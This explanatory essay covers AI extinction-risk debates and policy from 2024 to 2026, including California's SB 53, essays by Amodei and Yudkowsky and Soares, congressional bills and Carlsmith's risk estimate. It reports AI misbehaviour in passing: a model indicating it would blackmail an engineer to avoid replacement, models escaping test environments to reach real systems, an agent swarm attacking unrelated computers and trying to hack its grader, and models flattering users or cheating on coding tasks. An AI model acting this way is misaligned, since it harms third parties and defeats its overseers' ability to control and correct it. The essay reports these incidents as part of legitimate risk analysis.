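| Models covered | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million to train | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million |
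| Scale of harm | Mass casualties, or in some cases $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Not forbidden; the developer must publish its risk assessment |
| Outside audits | Every year | Not required |
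| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million |

SB 53 kept the threshold that Newsom had criticised and added a revenue test that excludes even more developers, so his objection to judging models by their size cannot explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. He more likely signed SB 53 because it requires much less of companies. The largest developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, but the law does not specify how good the plan must be. Amodei had warned in his 2024 letter that transparency alone might let companies declare very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval.

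Some of the material that opponents had compared to films did become law. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines catastrophic risk to include harm from a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if it does so outside a test and in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. By then this worry had some experimental support. The Assembly committee cited a test in which an Anthropic model, told that an engineer was about to replace it, indicated that it would blackmail him.

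SB 53 also did not require an estimate of extinction risk. Its standard is a "foreseeable and material" risk of harm far smaller than extinction. A lawmaker who thought extinction impossible could vote for the bill solely out of concern about cyberattacks, and someone with a p(doom) of 90% could support it as a way to gather evidence.

### Governments turn to opportunity

The federal government meanwhile moved in the opposite direction. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the duty to report on the most powerful models. Three days later he ordered officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI.

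In February heads of government and company leaders met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, a successor to the Bletchley summit. President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment in AI in France. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He allowed that some safety concerns remained, but suggested that when large companies ask for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the companies. Marc Andreessen had expressed much the same suspicion in 2023. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's declaration.

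Vance argued that excessive regulation could kill a young industry and that other countries would not wait. That can be a sound reason to accept some risk, but how much depends on the size of the danger. He did not discuss how large the danger was or offer evidence that it had become smaller.

A few days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute thus moved away from some of the present harms that critics said the doom story was crowding out, but continued its research on extreme risks. In July it launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research. The American institute, whose guidance Newsom had relied on in his veto, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June.

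The turn to opportunity was only partial. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, which left California free to pass SB 53.

### Company leaders who told both stories

The heads of two leading laboratories were now also writing at length about abundance. Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, shortly after the veto. He imagined AI rapidly advancing biology, helping to lift poor countries out of poverty, and strengthening democracy. He explained that he usually talked about risks because they stood between people and this future.

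Sam Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*, from June 2025, is the more confident essay. Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, yet he expected daily life to change less strangely than people feared, with each wonder soon becoming routine. As a condition, he said developers should first solve the alignment problem and then make superintelligence cheap and available to everyone, so that no person, company or country controlled too much of it. Most of the essay is about what happens after this, and it contains little about how to solve alignment or what to do if nobody succeeds. Calling the singularity gentle therefore assumes that developers will solve alignment, which is the point on which the two stories differ.

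### The case for a prohibition

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* three months later. They claim that if anyone, anywhere, builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They do not give a percentage for the chance of extinction.

Their argument begins with how developers make AI systems. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model's outputs score well, rather than writing down its goals, and they cannot tell from those numbers what the finished model will pursue. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected humans for having children and in doing so gave them a taste for sweet, energy-rich food. Humans then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but has almost no calories. A model trained to be helpful might likewise come to pursue something that merely accompanied helpfulness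 during training. If it were far more capable than people, Bostrom's argument about gathering resources and resisting shutdown would apply to it.

The philosopher William MacAskill objects that the comparison with evolution is misleading because evolution had no foresight, whereas developers can test a model, correct it, and look for warning signs inside it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers mostly select for behaviour they can observe, and that current models already do things their makers did not want, such as flattering users or cheating on programming tasks. These examples show that training is imprecise, but not that the errors grow with a model's abilities, and the prediction that everyone will die depends on something close to that.

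Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine Asterisk, thought that the book depended on a sudden jump in ability that it did little to defend. If progress is gradual, researchers can learn from many systems that are dangerous but can still be stopped. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that their argument does not require a sudden jump, because at some point a system becomes able to defeat humanity, and a method that worked on every weaker system has to work on that one at the first attempt. This reply is stronger than it may first appear, since gradual progress still includes that last step. But gradual progress also makes the step smaller, which gives more reason to expect that methods that worked just before it will keep working.

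Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, with limits on how many advanced chips anyone may gather without supervision. They want governments to enforce it, as a last resort, by destroying data centres. Someone who is nearly certain that building superintelligence would kill everyone can accept even a considerable risk of war to prevent it, but anyone who puts the probability at 10% has to compare the two dangers, and for that they need numerical estimates of the kind their book doesn't give.

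In October 2025, about three weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably. Bengio and Hinton signed, as did political opponents such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Obama. The 2023 pause letter had asked for six months, but the new statement set no time limit and placed the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence. It did not explain how scientists could reach a consensus about the safety of a system that nobody was allowed to develop, although research on weaker systems might provide part of the answer.

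### Amodei's return to binding rules

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei criticised "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that doom is inevitable and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about risk. But he thought the world was considerably closer to real danger than in 2023, when doomerist talk was at its height. According to Quartz, the dangers he discussed included bioterrorism, autocracy and labour-market upheaval. He also argued that the commercial and strategic rewards were so great that the companies and governments competing for them could hardly be relied on to slow down.

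The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accused Amodei of attacking people who speak plainly about the danger and thereby narrowing the range of actions that seem acceptable. Amodei's warnings overlap a good deal with those of the people he criticised. They differ most clearly over what to do, since Yudkowsky and Soares want everyone to stop building advanced AI and Amodei runs a company that is still building it.

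By June, Amodei wanted much more from governments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that transparency had been the right policy while nobody knew what form the risks would take, which is why Anthropic had supported SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. He now thought the risks were plain to see, mainly because the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had revealed serious dangers to cybersecurity. He proposed that qualified outsiders test every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release if the risk was unacceptable, much as aviation authorities can ground an unsafe aircraft.

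This goes further than SB 1047, under which developers would have judged for themselves whether a model was safe to release. It is also a striking change for Anthropic, which in 2024 made it a central objection to the original bill that the state could enforce rigid guidance before any harm occurred. Amodei says the evidence has changed, and his timing is at least consistent with his forecast of one to three years. Rivals might suspect that a company that already tests its models thoroughly would benefit from making everyone else do the same, which could be true even if Amodei is right about the evidence.

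In the same essay, Amodei asked for faster approval of new medicines. Drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through regulation, and he feared that discoveries made with AI would overwhelm the process. He suggested that regulators prepare to accept computer simulations in place of some animal tests and clinical experiments once the simulations prove reliable. Unlike Andreessen, who had treated caution about AI and caution about its products as the same mistake, Amodei wants more caution about the models and less about many of the products they help invent.

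He based the case for binding rules on AI abilities that people had already observed rather than on his own p(doom). He accepted that the most powerful systems might one day be more like nuclear material than aircraft, and that much harsher measures might then be necessary, but he did not want to adopt them before the evidence justified it. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this the central mistake, because the first conclusive evidence about a superintelligence might arrive too late for anyone to act on it.

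## September 2026: a resignation, a ten per cent figure and Congress

On 8 September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The next day a senior colleague who was staying at the company agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. By the following Monday the heads of several laboratories had called for slower progress, the president had dismissed the warnings, and senators were arguing over what a federal law should contain.

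### The resignation and the reply

Jacob Coxon, who was 27, had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns from an enormous body of text. In seven posts on X, Coxon wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and that those developing the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out.

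Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake. He thought that people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to develop the technology first. He called this a gamble that no private company should take. Stanciuc points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure it was under, but did not say it was fake. Coxon was optimistic about agreements between American laboratories but thought that preventing a global race might take a step as drastic as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

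Researchers had left both companies over safety before, but never with an audience this large. Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) counted 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. The timing probably helped, because that summer OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

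Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of this above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to solve it.

Hubinger's figure is more specific than most well-known estimates because he named both an outcome and a period. Dario Amodei's 10 to 25% is for a catastrophic outcome of some kind, with no deadline, so Hubinger's "more than 10%" is more alarming even though the numbers look similar. Spread evenly over ten years, Hubinger's figure comes to a little over 1% a year. Coxon gave no probability. He reported that his colleagues thought extinction was possible by about 2030, but someone could believe that and still put the chance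 at one in a thousand.

Commentators soon attacked Hubinger's 10% figure. The first politician to make use of the episode was Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, who responded that even the developers of AI "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity". His argument depended on who had made the admission, so it would have been the same if Hubinger had said 2%.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

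Amodei responded that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed with him. On Saturday 12 September he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling on the industry to slow the rate at which it makes models more capable. He gave two reasons, neither of which was a probability of doom.

The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. I. J. Good described this process in 1965, and Amodei thought it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

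His second reason was an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By Amodei's account, a swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to. Some sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and they tried to hack the "grader", the program that scored their performance. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same tendencies might be able to take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

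That is far short of extinction, but the forecast has a date, and by September 2027 people who test models should have a fair idea of whether any swarm could do this. The forecast also has to be an extrapolation, since according to Scribner, the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report found that current systems were not capable of causing humanity to lose control. Amodei could accept that finding and still want to slow down, because he was writing about the next systems.

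He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check how models are trained as well as how the finished models behave. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
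3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. That step does not itself slow development, but the other two would be hard to enforce without it, because no company could be sure that its rivals were keeping their word. Amodei also stressed that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, so his plan fell short of the temporary ban that Coxon thought might be needed.

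Amodei still thought that the pause the Future of Life Institute had asked for in 2023 had made little sense at the time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, and studying them to learn about the alignment of later models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, he wrote, can teach researchers a great deal, and an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable account of how the extra time would be used. But next year's models will presumably be more instructive still, so he needs a separate reason for slowing down now. His reason is that the dangerous abilities are close, which people who expect slow progress reject.

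Other company heads joined him over the weekend, Gibson reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose AI company was by then part of SpaceX, responded favourably. Musk had founded that company soon after signing the 2023 pause letter, so his support did not necessarily mean he would develop AI more slowly.

### "Slow yourselves down"

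Donald Trump, who was in Ireland that Sunday, blamed the warnings on "a lot of negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen", and said "Whoever wins AI wins". Basu, who collected the reactions in *Washington's AI paralysis* (2026), found it unclear whom Trump meant, since the calls to slow down were coming from the heads of America's leading laboratories.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, argued more carefully that if OpenAI and Anthropic truly thought AI was moving too fast, they could slow themselves down without using Washington to force their competitors to do the same. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, took up this argument on television on Sunday and rejected an emergency moratorium. He said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", but he did not want Congress to rush into rules for something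 it did not yet understand. He preferred to start with a summit of Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the laboratories.

Sacks's challenge is a fair test of sincerity, particularly for Anthropic, since a company that is ahead can give up some of its lead without falling behind. It is much weaker as a way of reducing the danger, because the other companies need not slow down too, and the most dangerous model may then come from whichever company worries least. Coxon had described this reasoning as the trap his colleagues were in.

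The companies might escape by slowing down together. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes one market-leading company as expecting to slow down or pause if its closest rivals did so "in a verifiable manner". But competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, which exists largely to stop rivals from restricting supply by agreement. The Lawfare article argues that uncertainty about the law, whether or not it is well founded, already discourages laboratories from cooperating on safety, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. Amodei likewise wrote that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The laboratories may therefore need Washington's help to coordinate a slowdown, although each can slow down on its own without it.

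### The bills in Congress

Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent but had no common plan. Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, called a meeting of his members, and Barack Obama privately urged the party to make AI a top priority. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a select committee with the power to compel testimony, and Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted OpenAI to open its models to federal safety reviews.

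Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, went furthest, with a bill unveiled on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules and model review procedures. The department would monitor leading systems for dangerous abilities, supervise the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare with existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", presumably meaning forced dissolution.

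The ban's effect would depend largely on how it defined superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This second test describes what people fear, but the first sets a far lower bar than the usual idea of superintelligence and is closer to what many writers call AGI. Five days before Coxon resigned, Altman had already described models as superhuman in many of their capabilities. A regulator who read the definition literally might have to ban products that people were using every day.

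Employees of the companies the bill would restrict endorsed it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out either very well or very badly, and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and was speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Cappelletti, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, where members had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

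Some people on the right also want to stop or slow AI development. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, had signed the 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence, putting him on the same side as Sanders. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, was investigating AI's "existential risk" and had his own safety bill. His colleague John Kennedy of Louisiana planned to introduce a "kill switch" bill on 16 September. In *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026), senators said they did not expect the Kennedy, Sanders or Hawley bills to advance.

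The proposal with the best prospects came from Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, who has more influence than anyone over what the Senate votes on. Their plan would require developers of the most powerful models to assess and report serious risks and take steps to prevent harm, according to KFGO's *Amy Klobuchar pushing bipartisan AI safety bill* (2026). *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), citing Senate aides, reports that companies would have a "duty of care", a legal obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models, but the federal courts would be involved.

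This is closer to the California bill that Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 than to the transparency law he signed a year later. Like both, it would not require anyone to estimate the probability of extinction.

On 16 September a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the Senate's leaders about the risks of the most advanced systems, which they described as "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential" in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They demanded mandatory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies. They also asked Congress to leave states free to pass stronger laws. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, as one would expect, but also groups that mainly defend consumers or families, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and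 the Institute for Family Studies.

By 29 September the Senate talks on AI safety had stalled, and Everett and Gold, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), reported that senators might not even introduce a bill before the November election. Any bill that passed would also have needed Trump's signature, or enough votes to override his veto. The debate was still about what a law should contain when Amodei published a new outline in November and when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed it on 2 December.

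### A voluntary accord and a second essay

Trump changed course faster than Congress did. At the end of September, about two weeks after dismissing the warnings, he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Trump had met executives including Musk, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026), he also backed the construction of more data centres and officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence". Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence the same week, but Trump's name applied to every AI system in use.

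The accord gave Johnson something like the summit he had asked for. Amodei wrote that it encouraged steps across the industry similar to his embedded evaluators, and by November Anthropic had begun working with some embedded evaluators of its own. The advocacy groups had already pointed out in their September letter that voluntary commitments like these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

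In November, Amodei (2026) asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out five elements of a possible federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing in general. In June he had wanted the government to be able to block the release of a dangerous model. A speed limit would apply earlier, to what a company does before it has anything to release. He wanted the law mainly to set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas, and he did not want compliance to protect companies from being sued for harm. But he still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

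He also rejected the idea behind many discussions of p(doom) that building AI is like rolling dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster". He argued that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. It can still be reasonable to state a probability, just as a runner can estimate her chance of finishing a marathon while she trains for it. Amodei had put his own estimate as high as 25% a year earlier. But a single figure combines a guess about how hard superintelligence is to control with a guess about how careful people will be, and a law can change only how careful people are.

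Mowshowitz agreed that carelessness can make the risk much worse. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he complained that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that good choices can make the risk very small. If no method now in prospect can control superintelligence, careful work by a company that is moving quickly does not save anyone. Mowshowitz also thought that Anthropic, by competing for the lead in order to set a good example, gives its rivals a reason to go faster. Amodei partly agrees, writing that being ahead accelerates the whole field, but he thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

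### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Sceptics saw a commercial motive in these warnings. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and warning that a product might overpower humanity also makes it sound very powerful. Venture capitalists allied with Trump revived Marc Andreessen's 2023 charge that the dominant companies wanted to lock in rules that suited them.

The charge of publicity-seeking fits the September warnings poorly. Coxon was leaving the industry. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose milder words in public to sound sensible, and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If so, they were understating their fears in public, although nobody else can check his account of those conversations. Hubinger told potential investors that his employer had no plan for its most serious problem, which is a poor way to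 promote a share offering. AI-related stocks fell around the world on the Monday after Amodei's essay, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026). One day's trading doesn't show much about anyone's motives, but the fall suggests that investors took the call to slow down as bad news.

The fear predates Coxon. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a policy institute. They wrote that their companies were close to fully automating that research and that doing so would pose serious risks. It is hard to see so many signatures as a marketing campaign, and even harder to see how an engineer would be marketing his employer by endorsing a bill that might dissolve it.

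The suspicion about favourable rules is harder to dismiss, because it does not require anyone to be lying. A common limit on the rate of progress tends to preserve the companies' existing ranking. Amodei recommended coordinated pacing partly because it would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The political scientist Dave Karpf made the point in mid-September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He welcomed Amodei's admission that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, and was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine. But he objected to letting Anthropic help decide how the industry should be policed, because it was winning the race, had just had two profitable quarters, and was preparing its own share offering.

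That objection holds even if every warning is sincere, because someone can honestly fear a disaster and still, without noticing, prefer the remedy that burdens him least. It makes sense, then, to judge the proposals by who would control them. Embedded evaluators whom a company chooses and can dismiss protect it from much criticism with little burden, whereas evaluators who answer to a regulator could stop a profitable model. Amodei asked governments to make the evaluators compulsory for other leading companies, and in November he refused to trade regulation for immunity from lawsuits. A company mainly interested in its own comfort would be unlikely to do either.

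Sincerity is also limited evidence. It shows that people with unusual access to unreleased models believe in the danger, and outsiders should take that seriously. But people who join a laboratory because they expect superintelligence are not a random sample, and they may reinforce one another's fears as easily as their hopes.

### Power bills and the midterms

Voters turned against parts of the AI industry in the November midterm elections, which followed the September warnings. Of 41 local measures on data centres, 40 went against the industry, but the election results did not necessarily reflect fears of doom.

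People who live near a proposed data centre have reasons to oppose it that are unrelated to superintelligence. It uses a great deal of electricity, which may raise their bills, and it employs few people after construction. Someone who thinks AI is an overpriced fad can vote against a data centre for these reasons, while someone who fears extinction gains little if it is built in the next county instead. The Sanders and Casar bill would lower power bills only incidentally, if at all. Near-unanimous local votes are therefore good evidence of what people think about data centres, but very weak evidence about p(doom).

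Amodei had suggested another reading in June, when he described opposition to data centres as "largely a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI" (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). He therefore proposed economic remedies, such as better data on lost jobs, wage insurance and possibly a universal basic income. He may be right about the jobs, but this view is convenient for the head of a company that needs data centres, because it treats a complaint about a particular building as a complaint about something else.

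In Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues' message tests, people's concern rose when campaigners talked about jobs. If voters in 2026 were similar, worries about work and household costs probably moved more of them than Hubinger's 10% did. Fear of extinction had a clearer effect on politicians. Rogers credited Amodei's essay with changing his mind, and a candidate in a closely fought state would hardly have announced this if he had expected it to lose him votes. But he asked for time for government to catch up, which a voter worried about her job might also want.

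### Beyond Washington

In the week that Coxon resigned, Volker Türk, the United Nations' human rights chief, made a non-binding appeal to countries to put "cast-iron guarantees" around the safety of AI "before it is too late". During a Chinese state visit to Washington that month, the White House moved to set up a hotline through which the US and Chinese governments could report AI incidents to each other.

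A hotline could matter a great deal in an emergency. If a swarm of agents of the kind Amodei feared attacked Chinese systems from American computers, for instance, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the attack was deliberate. But a hotline does not limit what either country builds. The policy institute IFP wants the two governments to use their talks to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. Without verification, each country would have to trust the other's promise to slow down, and the laboratories had already shown how little they were willing to do on trust.

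## Multiplying premises: Carlsmith's estimate of risk from power-seeking AI

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report cited by the 2023 pause letter, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) put the chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 5%. Carlsmith was an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. Most people who state a p(doom) give only the final number, but Carlsmith split the argument into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied them. A reader who rejects the result can therefore look for the step that produced it.

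### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith shares Bostrom's worry that power helps with nearly any goal. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

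| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: by 2070, people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Damaging failures: some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
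| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The full sum is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051.

The two 40% figures lower the total the most. On alignment difficulty, Carlsmith expected a fully safe system to be very hard to build, because developers do not directly control a system's goals. But he expected ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems, and fear of liability to discourage companies from using them. On disempowerment, he noted that a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. A disaster of that size might frighten governments into acting while they still could.

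He was more pessimistic about damaging failures. He thought that if dangerous systems are easier to build and profitable to use, less responsible developers will use them and put pressure on the rest to follow.

Carlsmith admitted that he had not thought much about the last premise, which is largely a judgement about values. He gave a 5% chance that permanent disempowerment would not be a catastrophe, since the AI systems in charge might create a good future.

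### How far the total moves

Adding ten percentage points to every factor, and capping the last at 100%, gives 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1.00 ≈ 12.7%. Subtracting ten points from every factor gives 0.55 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.55 × 0.30 × 0.85 ≈ 1.6%. The first result is nearly eight times the second, yet few people could say whether their confidence in one of these premises is 40% or 50%.

Carlsmith ran a similar test with his own low and high estimates and got totals from about 1% to about 40%. He added that even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

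In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. His note announcing the change gives no reasons and no new figures for the premises. Even if he had become certain that people would build such systems by 2070, his other five numbers would have brought the total only to 7.9%, so he must also have become more worried about a later step or about routes to disaster outside the six premises. A reader in 2026 who is convinced of the first premise by recent AI agents, and accepts everything else Carlsmith wrote in 2021, should put the risk at about 8%.

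### Does a long chain push the answer down?

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about a 2% chance of winning. By late March Trump had passed four. Two more stages at 50% each would have left him with a 25% chance, but according to *Multiple stage fallacy*, prediction markets gave him 75%, and he won the nomination.

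One surprising result does not prove a forecast wrong, since events with a 2% chance do happen. The gap between 25% and 75% is stronger evidence of a mistake. A candidate who survives scrutiny and wins early states has shown strengths that will help him later, and a flat 50% at every stage ignores this. In *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky used Silver's forecast as a clear example of an error that he thinks people should avoid in general.

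Multiplying probabilities is valid even when the premises are closely connected, because the probability that two things both happen is always the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. People go wrong when they fail to imagine how much they would have learned by the time the earlier premises came true.

An invented example shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose that AI is either hard to control, in which case each of four steps towards disaster has an 80% chance of happening, or easy to control, in which case each has a 20% chance. If both possibilities are equally likely, each step considered alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying the four chances gives 6%. But each step that happens is evidence that AI is hard to control, so the chances of the second, third and fourth steps should rise to 68%, 76% and 79%. Multiplying these by the first step's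 50% gives the correct answer of 21%, more than three times as high.

Some reviewers of Carlsmith's report seem to have made this mistake. Open Philanthropy had invited outside reviewers to give their own probabilities, and Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, gave six that multiply to 0.4%. In the discussion under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he wrote that he would have guessed closer to a couple of per cent and suspected some downward bias. Carlsmith agreed that this was possible. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave probabilities that multiply to 44% but put the risk at 65%, partly because he distrusted the method.

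The company Good Judgment later asked its superforecasters, people with a measured record of high accuracy on short-term questions, to estimate the probabilities of the same premises. As Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, their median answers multiply to about 0.2%, but their median estimate for the whole argument was 1%. Medians need not multiply exactly, but a fivefold gap is large enough to take seriously.

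However, when a contestant in a 2022 essay competition put similar steps to 42 people interested in AI risk, their direct estimates roughly matched the results of multiplying their probabilities for each step. Where the two differ, the direct estimate may be the wrong one. The programmer Jeff Kaufman defends multiplying in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman had wanted it to work, and had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up. He thinks listing the steps makes people consider obstacles they would otherwise overlook.

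Carlsmith replied similarly in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, arguing that leaving a claim in one piece can hide how many things must be true for it to hold. He also tried a version with three premises, 65% × 35% × 20%, which again came to about 5%. He didn't think this ruled out bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

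### Survival as the thing that needs explaining

Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares praised the report as clear and well reasoned in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, but he thought its chain of premises should be reversed, because survival was the outcome that required many things to go right. The forecaster Eli Lifland made a related criticism in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He noted that Carlsmith had asked how people might avoid a catastrophe, when he could have asked how they would reach a state in which one was extremely unlikely.

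The choice matters a great deal to anyone reluctant to go above 80% on any single step. With five steps at 80% each, doom has a 33% chance if it requires all five, and a 67% chance if survival does. The discussants quoted in *A model-based approach to AI existential risk*, which rebuilds Carlsmith's model with ranges, agreed that his version leans towards optimism. They wanted some balance between his version and the pessimistic one, and did not think that simply switching to the pessimistic one would correct the problem.

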